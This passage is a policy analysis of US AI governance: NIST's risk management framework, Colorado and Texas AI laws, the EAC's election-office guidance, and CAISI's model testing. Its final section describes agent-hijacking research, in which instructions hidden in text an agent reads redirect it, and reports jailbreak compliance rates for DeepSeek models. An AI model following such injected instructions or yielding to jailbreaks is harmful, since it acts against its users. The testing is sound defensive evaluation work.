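NIST could also be specific about narrower subjects, as it was in its face recognition tests. Version 1.0 suggests "profiles" that adapt the framework to a particular use, such as hiring or fair housing, but NIST has published neither of these two. In a hiring profile, NIST could have specified which measure of fairness fits each stage of recruitment and what evidence supports the choice.

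Newer guidance takes the same approach. In August 2026 NIST released a draft method for testing AI, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage process in which organizations build their own assessments instead of relying on uniform tests. The process should help companies that do not know how to design a test, but different companies' results will still be hard to compare.

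The framework is more useful to organizations that want to manage risk well and need somewhere to start. EPIC, a privacy group that had commented on both drafts, wrote in *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that the guidance "would improve business practices for most." In a later commentary, EPIC read the Measure function as a call for regular testing of validity, safety, security and fairness. A company that had never tested its AI systems would learn a good deal from that list.

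### The 2023 order and the generative AI profile

NIST published version 1.0 eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it had designed the framework mainly around earlier kinds of AI. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The order also told NIST to write a companion to its guidance on secure software, and guidelines for testing AI models, including by deliberately attacking them.

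NIST published the generative AI profile on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order. It could work that quickly partly because it had already convened a public working group on the subject, with more than 2,500 members.

The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "confabulation," in which a model confidently states something false. Others include help with making chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data, harmful bias, and easier large-scale production of misleading content. NIST suggests about 200 actions, each linked to an outcome in the main framework and to the risks it addresses. The profile is more concrete than version 1.0, but it still leaves organizations to set their own thresholds.

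President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not cancel the AI RMF, which Congress had required by statute. NIST's status page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered the profile in 2026.

Both documents are getting old. NIST has not updated version 1.0 of the framework in nearly four years, although it planned a numbering system for minor revisions and a formal review by 2028. It wrote the profile before companies widely deployed AI agents that browse, buy things and run code on their own. Many of the framework's outcomes, such as monitoring a system in use and being able to shut it off, also apply to agents, but both documents contain little advice on how much authority a company should give an agent.

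### Evidence of use

On the day NIST released version 1.0, it published statements from organizations that had committed to use or promote the framework. These are poor evidence of uptake because nobody had yet been able to use the final text. Later statements are often vague. Bhavin Shah, the founder of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee in June 2025 that NIST's guidelines contained "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow," according to News From The States. That does not show which recommendations the company follows, or whether it would have done the same things without NIST.

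Such survey answers would be hard to interpret because NIST lets organizations choose among the 72 outcomes. One company could call itself a user after adopting five and another after adopting all. The Government Accountability Office faced the same problem when it tried to count users of the Cybersecurity Framework. A useful survey of the AI RMF would need a random sample of companies and questions about particular outcomes and when each practice began.

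Researchers could also compare the documents AI developers published about their models before and after January 2023 with the outcomes listed in the framework. That would be better evidence than a survey, though companies might have changed their documents because of European law, customers' demands or one another's example. No published study appears to separate NIST's influence from these causes.

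In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST promised to work with others on evaluating its effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST does not appear to have published such an evaluation. The framework's vocabulary has spread to some extent. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, for example, cites the framework among the federal definitions of AI.

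Government purchasing would be a stronger test of uptake, but unlike NIST's information security standards, the AI RMF is not mandatory for agencies under federal law. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office instead set its own minimum practices for agencies' use of AI in decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include testing before use and human oversight.

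A 2026 House bill, whose text FedScoop (2026) posted, would tie agencies' use of AI more closely to NIST's work. It provides for guidelines on building agency profiles "consistent with the framework," recommended training for agencies that buy AI, and performance indicators. The indicators could finally show whether agencies change their practices, if Congress passes the bill and someone collects the data.

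### What happened to the Colorado and Texas laws

State laws have given companies the clearest legal reasons to follow the AI RMF, but the most ambitious of them never took effect.

| Law | Role of NIST's framework | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Following it could help to show that a company had taken reasonable care | Repealed before taking effect |
| Colorado, 2026 | The law no longer requires a risk management program | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
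| Texas, 2025 | Following the generative AI profile can support a legal defense | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| Montana, 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls must consider it when writing a risk policy | Enacted |
| Virginia, 2025 | Following it would have helped companies to show compliance | Vetoed in March 2025 |

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and loans. It required companies that used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies could show that care by running a risk management program consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). This would have given them a strong incentive to adopt the framework without requiring it.

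Businesses opposed the act, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 but postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, and the Justice Department intervened (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement law on May 14.

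The new law requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence an important decision, and to give them more information if the outcome is unfavorable. It drops the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked the state's attorney general to revise his proposed rules for carrying out the law, objecting to the short time to comply and to possible conflicts with other laws.

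Companies had two years to prepare for the 2024 act, and some may have adopted NIST's framework to do so. If most of them drop their programs now that the duty is gone, that would suggest the legal benefit mattered more to them than the advice. The repeal, in which NIST had no part, also shows that guidance can lose influence for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act uses NIST's work more narrowly. It mostly forbids deliberate misuse of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can defend itself if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework.

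This gives companies only a weak incentive to test for the kind of bias in the hiring example. Under the Texas law, a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. A company that never measures the difference therefore runs little risk under this law, although federal employment law may still apply.

### The instruction to revise

On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave NIST many tasks, most of them assigned to CAISI or related to testing. The plan also directed NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." NIST repeats the instruction in a notice on the online copy of version 1.0.

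The instruction would affect some parts of the framework much more than others. The Govern function includes a category on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility," and a Map outcome calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. Misinformation comes up more in the generative AI profile than in the framework itself. It is less clear what the instruction would remove on climate change, because Measure 2.12 covers "environmental impact and sustainability" in general, while the Playbook suggests estimating a system's greenhouse gas emissions. NIST could delete the text on emissions and keep the text on energy use, or delete the whole outcome.

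The framework will probably still cover fairness and bias in some form. The 2020 act requires NIST to define both in the framework, and makes support for standards to test AI for bias part of NIST's mission. An executive instruction cannot override a statute. But NIST could keep the definitions and still cut much of the practical advice on measuring differences between groups.

The administration presented the change as a defense of free speech. According to the plan, the government should not interfere with free expression through AI, and the AI it buys should pursue truth rather than "social engineering agendas." This argument has some force where the framework mixes policy preferences with technical advice. NIST wrote in version 1.0 that a diverse team "contributes to more open sharing of ideas and assumptions," but it offered no measurements showing that such teams build safer AI. People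 can reasonably disagree about whether a technical agency should recommend how companies choose their staff.

Critics can answer that the White House told NIST which topics to remove but gave no evidence that the advice on them was wrong. Generative models can produce false content cheaply, and that risk does not depend on anyone's views about free speech. A company can want to know how often its model invents facts without wanting to censor its users. Data centers' energy and water use can also be measured, and one of the June 2026 House bills would have NIST develop metrics for it.

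How much the revision harms the framework's accuracy will depend on what NIST cuts. Cutting the category on workforce diversity would remove little testable content. Cutting the advice on comparing error rates between groups would do far more harm, because the framework would no longer address the large differences that NIST's own face recognition study found.

The instruction harms NIST's independence whatever the final wording, because users now know that a president can tell the agency which risks to leave out, and they may wonder what else staff have avoided. A future administration could put the topics back, and a company planning for several years may prefer an international standard, such as ISO 42001 on managing AI, that does not change after an American election. The case is less serious in one respect than the NSA's secret influence on the Dual EC random number generator, because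 the White House published its instruction and anyone can compare the old and new versions and judge the changes.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework yet. In March, NIST (2026) listed one among its coming work, and in June its status page still described version 1.0 as under revision. Deleting a few passages should not take more than 16 months, since the whole framework took only 18 to write. NIST may be planning a broader update, or it may have had too few staff or no agreement on what to change. A company that wants to adopt the framework now knows that the text will change but not how.

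In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. It has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, on AI and computer security, but based it on the Cybersecurity Framework instead of the AI RMF.

Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST has begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The laboratory program responsible for the AI RMF now describes its mission as strengthening trust in super intelligence and claims more than 40 years of expertise in related research. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, which would not describe most systems the AI RMF covers, such as software that screens job applications. If NIST used the new term in the framework, readers might no longer be sure which systems the advice was for.

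Changes to the generative AI profile would also affect Texas law. The state's defense refers to the most recent version, so when NIST revises the profile, it will change what companies must do to qualify for the defense without a vote by the legislature.

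## The EAC's AI guidance for election offices

NIST wrote the AI RMF for organizations of every kind, while the EAC has written much shorter advice for the state and local officials who run elections. Many of these officials work in small offices without technical staff. They can use AI for their own work, and they also have to deal with other people's use of it, such as a faked recording of an election official or a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling place. The EAC's newest guide covers only office use, but three senators have proposed a law that would require the agency to address both.

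### Three short publications

The EAC published an AI toolkit in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. The agency described it in its newsletter as a general introduction to AI tools and to the opportunities and threats they create for election offices (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2023). In 2024 the agency added a sheet on AI to its "60 Second Security" series. According to the agency's online catalog, the sheet should help officials quickly spot and address AI-related security problems.

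The third publication, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (March 2026), is eight pages long. It presents five cases of AI use in election offices, followed by a checklist and a list of safeguards. For further reading, the EAC points officials only to its own documents from 2023 and 2024. *AI in Action* mentions neither the AI RMF nor the advice other groups have written for election officials.

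The EAC had little in-house expertise. It told the White House budget office in its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) that it had no dedicated AI staff apart from its Chief AI Officer. For *AI in Action*, it relied on the National Conference of State Legislatures, which did supporting research and convened a focus group of election officials.

### Five cases from unnamed offices

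| Task | What staff asked AI to do | Problems the EAC reports |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Draft a year of posts about deadlines and events | Overly formal language and wrong terms |
| Poll worker schedules | Assign shifts from a spreadsheet of skills, preferences and constraints | A flawed first attempt; AI needed detailed instructions |
| Turnout forecasts | Suggest a forecasting method and apply it to past primaries | None |
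| Meeting minutes | Transcribe recordings, then list topics and motions | Words nobody had spoken, misheard technical terms and mislabeled speakers |
| Poll worker training | Turn manuals into lessons with quiz questions | None, but staff must check the results against local practice |

The advice accompanying these cases is mostly sound. The EAC tells officials to start with low-risk tasks, check every date and legal requirement, have a person review everything AI produces, and tell the public when AI has helped write voter materials.

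But some of the cases do not fit the safeguards. The EAC warns officials never to put personally identifiable information into AI. A spreadsheet for scheduling poll workers would normally contain their names, and the office in the example also had to consider who lived near which polling place and who could not work together. The EAC does not say whether that office removed the names first. The EAC also tells officials never to enter "unpublished information," yet in its checklist it recommends internal emails and memos as a first project. A careful official could reconcile these instructions, for example by using codes instead of names, but a beginner would need to be told how.

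The EAC also leaves out advice on buying AI products. *AI in Action* contains no questions for officials to ask vendors, although the EAC had already worked out several for itself. Its compliance plan for its own staff is much stricter than its guidance for election offices. The agency plans to log each proposed use of AI, complete a checklist before deployment, and require performance metrics from vendors. If it cannot inspect a vendor's model, it will monitor the model's output.

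### Working through the turnout forecast

The turnout example is the most technical of the five. Election offices forecast turnout so that they have enough ballots, staff and equipment. According to the EAC, one office went through four steps:

1. Staff asked an AI tool how to predict an event from data on several similar past events.
2. They took data from five past primaries and worked out what share of all early voters had voted on each day.
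3. They had the tool predict turnout for days whose results they already knew, and an official refined the model to match what had happened.
4. During a later primary, they used the first day's turnout to forecast the rest.

The method is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that in five past primaries, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 percent of all early voters voted on the first day, an average of 10 percent. If 1,300 people vote on the first day of the next primary, the forecast is 1,300 ÷ 0.10, or 13,000 early voters.

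That forecast is very uncertain. If the first day is 12 percent of the total, as in one of the past primaries, about 10,800 people will vote early, but if it is 8 percent, about 16,250 will. One way to measure the uncertainty is to leave out each past primary in turn and forecast it from the other four. The table shows the results, using the same invented shares and assuming that 10,000 people voted early each time.

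| Primary left out | First-day voters | Forecast from the other four | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 7,619 | 24% too low |
| B | 900 | 8,780 | 12% too low |
| C | 1,000 | 10,000 | None |
| D | 1,100 | 11,282 | 13% too high |
| E | 1,200 | 12,632 | 26% too high |

The average error is 15 percent, so an office that planned for exactly the forecast number could be short of staff or equipment. The EAC advises officials to test a method by "predicting" answers they already know, which is good advice for any AI tool. But it does not warn them to keep the test data separate from the data they used to build the model. The official in the example adjusted the model to fit past results. With only five primaries, a model can easily fit all of them and still fail on the sixth.

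The EAC also omits most of what another office would need to judge the example. It does not name the tool or its version, give the size of the office, or report how close the forecast came to actual turnout. It doesn't compare the forecast with a plain spreadsheet average, which might have done as well, or say whether the office changed any plans because of it. The agency lists ordering ballots first among the uses of turnout forecasts, but a forecast that depends on the first day of voting would come too late for most printing orders.

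The other cases have the same gaps. Under the checklist, offices should record the time and money AI saves them, but none of the five cases includes such a figure. The EAC chose offices that had "successfully used AI tools," so readers learn little about how often such projects fail. The offices are anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them for details.

Even a small team can produce better evidence. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on practical questions about voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that they were about 92 to 95 percent accurate on most questions about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. They were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The EAC warns that AI may "perform differently across languages," but an official deciding whether to use it for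 Spanish voter materials would also want to know how large the difference is.

### Other guidance for the same readers

The EAC was an early source of AI advice for election officials, and it is one of many. Much of the other guidance appeared shortly before the 2024 election, and most of it deals with threats. A fact sheet from CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, describes how attackers might use AI against election processes, offices, officials and vendors. It cites news stories and security firms' reports for its examples, so readers can check them. It also gives specific defenses, including phishing-resistant login methods, email settings that make it harder to fake an office's address, and a changing passphrase for confirming a caller's identity.

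CISA's main judgment was that generative AI "will likely not introduce new risks" in 2024 but might amplify old ones. This let CISA recommend security measures its staff already knew well. The fact sheet, written for that year's election, is dated January 18, 2024, so its account of what attackers can do is now nearly three years old.

Nonprofits produced longer guides. *The ASD AI elections Security Handbook*, published by the Alliance for Securing Democracy in February 2024, explained how AI tools could worsen existing weaknesses in elections. The Institute for the Future's *AI scenario planner to prepare election officials for 2024 elections* describes a set of scenarios for officials to rehearse, which the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, worked on with two other groups. The planner drew on an exercise that Arizona officials had held in December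 2023. Another exercise asked officials how they would respond to an AI-written message that appeared to come from their secretary of state's chief lawyer. The remedies included checking the email address or calling the sender back, according to Governing.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, also tested its ideas on officials. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) reports on exercises in five states over four months. The scenarios included impersonation of election officials, false information about how to vote, and AI-generated spam that could overwhelm an office. The report is easier to evaluate than the EAC's anonymous cases because it has named authors and identifies its exercises as the source of its findings.

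The closest rival to *AI in Action* comes from Arizona State University, whose AI & Elections Clinic helps offices use AI as well as defend against it. In April 2026, the clinic opened an online collection of tools and case studies, and in May it invited offices to join a pilot project on writing AI policies. The university also worked with the nonprofit CivAI and The Elections Group on CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), which encourages officials to learn AI's constructive uses and its dangers.

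The AI & Elections Clinic's *Learning Curve* reports that participants' average confidence in their understanding of AI tools for election work, as they rated it themselves, rose from 4.81 to 6.98 on a ten-point scale after an hour-long presentation. People often feel more confident right after a class, and the clinic did not test what participants knew or what they did back at work. The EAC does not appear to have published even this much about the effect of its AI documents.

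Federal help with threats has become scarcer since these guides came out. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that election officials no longer get the training and free services that CISA used to provide, and that many would now refuse such help because they do not trust the federal government. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between federal agencies and the states was weakening before the midterms, while AI made it cheaper for foreign governments to produce deceptive messages. CISA's retreat makes the EAC more important as a source of federal advice, but the EAC has not replaced the lost help. *AI in Action* contains nothing on deepfakes, disinformation or AI-assisted attacks.

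### How many offices use AI

The best figures come from the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). The center emailed 8,760 local officials between January 27 and February 26, 2026, and 834 responded.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their work | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Want government guidance on using AI | 31% | – | 46% |

In the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), another 19 percent did not want such guidance, leaving about a third with no clear preference. AI vendors had approached 19 percent of officials, more than the share using AI. Officials used AI mostly for routine work, such as drafting social media posts and press releases or creating graphics.

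The center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction and gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the people asked answered, and the margin does not account for how they might differ from those who did not. Still, the center used similar surveys in all three years, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

The center does not report how many officials had seen the EAC's guidance. Nearly half of the officials surveyed wanted government advice on AI more than two years after the EAC published its toolkit. The toolkit may not have reached them or answered their questions, or they may have wanted advice from their own state. The survey closed before *AI in Action* appeared, so the guide cannot have caused the doubling in use. The most common use in the survey, drafting social media posts, is also the first case in the guide, which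 suggests the EAC was describing what offices already did.

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) does publish figures on the reach of its other products. In 2025 it distributed more than 3,500 copies of a card deck for rehearsing emergencies, up from 250 a year earlier. Its online community for election officials had more than 600 documents, with about 8,400 views in total, or roughly 14 each. Election offices will evidently take short, practical material from the EAC, but a document that is only posted online may reach very few of them.

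The Brennan Center could use its next survey to test whether the guide has any effect. It could ask officials whether their offices require human review, keep personal information out of AI tools and record their AI use, three practices on the EAC's checklist. It could then compare officials who had read the guide with similar officials who had not.

### The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act

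Senators Amy Klobuchar, Susan Collins and Mark Kelly want the EAC to do much more. Their *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (S. 2346, 2025) would require the commission to consult NIST and issue voluntary guidelines for election offices within 60 days of enactment. The guidelines would have to cover four topics, some of which the EAC has already written about.

| Required topic | What the EAC already has | What is missing |
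|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of using AI to run elections | The 2023 toolkit and *AI in Action* | Error rates, comparisons of tools, advice on vendors |
| Cybersecurity risks | The 2024 security sheet | An update for newer AI systems |
| How AI-generated information affects the sharing of accurate election information, and how offices should respond | Advice on checking an office's own AI output | Advice on wrong answers that voters get from chatbots |
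| How AI-generated information spreads disinformation that undermines trust | The toolkit's general account of threats | A plan for responding |

The third topic is how to keep chatbots from confusing one place's election rules with another's. West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, pointed out that several states have a Harrison County, so a voter who asks a chatbot about Harrison County without naming the state may get another state's rules, according to ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). The EAC could advise offices on how to present their information online to make such mistakes less likely, but someone would first have to test what works.

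An earlier version of the bill, S. 3897, got further. When Klobuchar and Collins introduced it in March 2024, it required only the guidelines. In May the Senate Rules Committee added a study of AI's role in the 2024 elections, due on November 5, 2025, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. The committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its sponsors, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. A companion House bill, with sponsors from both parties, did not leave committee.

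The new version of the bill was still in the Rules Committee in June 2026 and had not been voted on, according to PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. The new version moved the study's due date to July 31, 2026, which has also passed, so the study would already be overdue if Congress enacted the bill unchanged. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence technologies" or provide money for either agency.

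### Could the EAC do it in 60 days?

The EAC has never finished a major standard nearly that fast. Its voting system guidelines took years, but they are far longer and more technical. A fairer comparison is its proposed standards for election audits, which are also voluntary advice for election offices. In March 2026 the agency invited public comment on a finished draft, with a deadline of April 27 (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026). For AI, the agency would have to consult NIST, write a draft, and get the commissioners' approval in about the time it might otherwise spend on public comment alone.

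Even NIST needed 270 days for its generative AI profile, although it already had a working group. In 60 days the EAC could probably combine its three publications with CISA's advice and the nonprofits' scenarios, but it could not run new tests of AI tools or find out how well its recommendations work in practice. The bill would let the EAC update the guidelines after the study, but by then offices might already have written their policies.

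A short deadline helps election officials, who plan around fixed dates and have little use for even perfect advice after the election. The bill doesn't require public comment or review by the EAC's advisory boards, so the agency could move faster than it does with voting machines. But the less time the EAC has, the more its guidelines will depend on what others have already published.

### Could it issue guidelines without commissioners?

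The lack of commissioners has been a more basic obstacle than the deadline since the president emptied the commission in July 2026. S. 2346 would assign the guidelines to "the Election Assistance Commission," without mentioning the executive director or staff. Under the list of permitted work that the EAC published in August, staff cannot adopt new policy or final HAVA reports without commissioners.

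The list does leave staff some room. They may carry on public outreach and "clearinghouse functions" (collecting and sharing information about running elections), so they could probably publish more case studies like those in *AI in Action*. They may also draft policies for future commissioners, so they could consult NIST and prepare the AI guidelines.

It is less certain whether staff could issue the guidelines themselves. S. 2346 would stand alone instead of amending HAVA, so one could argue that a direct order from Congress would be enough and that HAVA's three-vote rule, which covers actions under that law, would not apply. But a commission with no members cannot easily issue anything. Existing delegations to staff are for particular programs, and none on the August list clearly covers formal guidelines ordered by Congress. The more cautious reading is that staff would have to wait for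 commissioners. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and the August list is only the agency's own view of its powers.

Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence requiring the executive director to issue the guidelines if the commission lacked a quorum. The advice would come out sooner, but without a bipartisan vote, which helps assure officials that advice on a subject as contested as election disinformation is not partisan. Without that vote, guidelines from an agency whose commissioners the president had just removed might persuade fewer people.

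### Is modest advice enough?

Supporters of the EAC's approach can point out that most offices don't need more than it offers. About one official in six uses AI, mostly for posts and graphics. Someone drafting a registration deadline reminder needs to know to check the date, and a framework as long as the AI RMF would be a distraction. The EAC's guide takes a few minutes to read and does not favor any company's product, and its safeguards will remain useful as the tools change. Bode and Groome report that even officials with access to AI often lack the skills and time to use it well. A simple checklist suits these officials better than a technical standard they are unlikely to read.

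The EAC understands election offices. Its advice that AI should never replace human judgment suits work in which mistakes can deprive people of their vote, and the cases it discusses come from ordinary election work. An AI laboratory could test models far more thoroughly but might not know that poll worker schedules have to meet party balance requirements.

However, the guide encourages offices to go beyond low-risk tasks without giving them the evidence to do so safely. Forecasting turnout and assigning poll workers affect whether a polling place has enough workers and complies with the law. Human review works well for social media posts, where the reviewer can see mistakes, but less well for forecasts, because nobody can see that a forecast is wrong until voters arrive. The guide is also written for staff who type a request and read the answer, so it gives no advice on AI agents that can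 act without someone approving each step.

The EAC could improve much of the guidance without more staff or a new law. For instance, it could ask the office in the turnout example for permission to publish its name, the tool it used, and its forecasts beside the actual results. That would give other offices evidence they could check instead of an anecdote, and the agency's clearinghouse role already appears to allow it.

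## The federal center that tests advanced AI models

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does hands-on testing that the EAC cannot. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and security holes, often before the developers release them. It has no legal power over the developers and only about $10 million a year in funding. In 2026 it lost two directors in three months and stopped publishing its results.

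### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Late that year it published results from tests it ran with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

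The Trump administration kept the center but changed its purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The center would focus on security risks and foreign competition, and serve as the industry's main government contact for testing.

A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the center 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025. They include measuring whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, comparing American and foreign AI, and developing voluntary standards. The plan also calls for evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. These are recommendations that do not bind any agency and came with no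 dedicated funding.

In the fall of 2026, after the president's order on "super intelligence," the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

### How the center gets access

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. According to a March 2026 NIST briefing, these agreements let CAISI's staff use models before and after release, and the staff share their results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that staff can try to break its safeguards. An ordinary user could lose their account for doing this.

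On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supplied models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

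The center relies on other organizations for expertise as well as for models. It chairs a federal task force on the national security risks of AI, whose members include the NSA and the Energy Department. It also has research agreements with outside evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, that give it access to their private tests. Defenders of small agencies recommend a similar arrangement, in which a few specialists draw on the expertise of many others.

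The price is secrecy. CAISI has published only a few of its 40 or more evaluations, and outsiders cannot tell whether these are typical.

### Reconciling the budget figures

Five figures for CAISI's budget are in circulation, and they differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress allowed for the center in fiscal 2026 |
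| $11 million | The base from which NIST plans its 2027 budget |
| $15 million | The $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| $27 million | The 2027 request, counted as the $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion |
| $28 million | The 2027 request, counted as the $11 million base plus the full $17 million increase for NIST's AI program |

The first figure, $10 million, is the safest estimate of the center's annual funding. Congress set aside that amount within the $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to a letter to appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The $11 million figure comes from slides by Gates and Szakal. The extra million may be general laboratory money or due to rounding.

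The $15 million and $27 million figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Its larger figure for 2026 is a fair measure of what CAISI could spend that year. But the loan came from a federal fund for modernizing technology, was meant for a narrower purpose than the center's current mission, and runs out. IFP's and NIST's figures for the 2027 request differ by about $1 million because NIST's budget office assigns CAISI the AI program's whole increase, while IFP counts only the planned expansion.

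CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. NIST's budget lists 82 full-time equivalents for its whole AI program in fiscal 2026, including people who work on face recognition and the AI RMF. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, $195,200 in salary plus overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing. Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies would add to that number.

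IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to run basic tests and write baseline standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running the tests and following the field. IFP campaigns for more NIST funding and signed ARI's letter, so it has a reason to favor a high estimate. But it has published its method and a spreadsheet, so others can change the assumptions and see how the estimate changes.

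### Hijacked agents

CAISI's work on "agent hijacking" is a good example of what a small technical team can do. An AI agent doing a task such as sorting someone's email reads text written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

In January 2025 the center tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces that researchers in Zurich had built for testing agents. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. The center's staff then wrote new attacks aimed at that model, and the best one worked 81 percent of the time. A developer who had relied on the first figure would have greatly underestimated the risk.

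The staff also tested repeated attacks, since a model can respond differently to the same text each time. On one set of tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent over 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80 percent because some of the malicious tasks kept failing. A single average for "robustness" therefore obscures the difference between attacks that nearly always work when repeated and attacks that seldom do.

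CAISI published its improved test code so others could rerun the work. It has since built an imitation office software suite, filled with thousands of realistic files that language models generated. It also built a system that automatically searches for better attacks by repeatedly altering the ones that work. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to exploit each model, which is more informative than a pass rate against a fixed list of attacks.

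This work meets the tests for credibility better than most NIST and EAC guidance on AI. But the first experiment covered only one model in simulated settings, and nobody appears to have counted how many developers changed their own testing afterward.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center's best-known report, published on September 30, 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the center's staff could download the models and run them on their own servers.

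| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Overtly malicious requests made with a common trick for evading safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent, compared with 8 percent for the American models |
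| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, attacked the report as an attempt to turn openly shared research into a security scare. He pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or hidden spying in the models. This is a fair objection to how officials presented the results, since Lutnick used them to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." But it does not undermine the measurements, because a company that builds an email agent on a model that strangers can easily hijack has a security problem, whatever the model's maker intended.

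Outsiders can also check much of this report because anyone can download the same models, but they cannot check CAISI's tests of unreleased American models. The AI Action Plan also asks the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while its agreements keep its findings about American companies confidential. Readers who see only the public reports will learn much more about DeepSeek's faults than about those of its American rivals, and they cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the models themselves.

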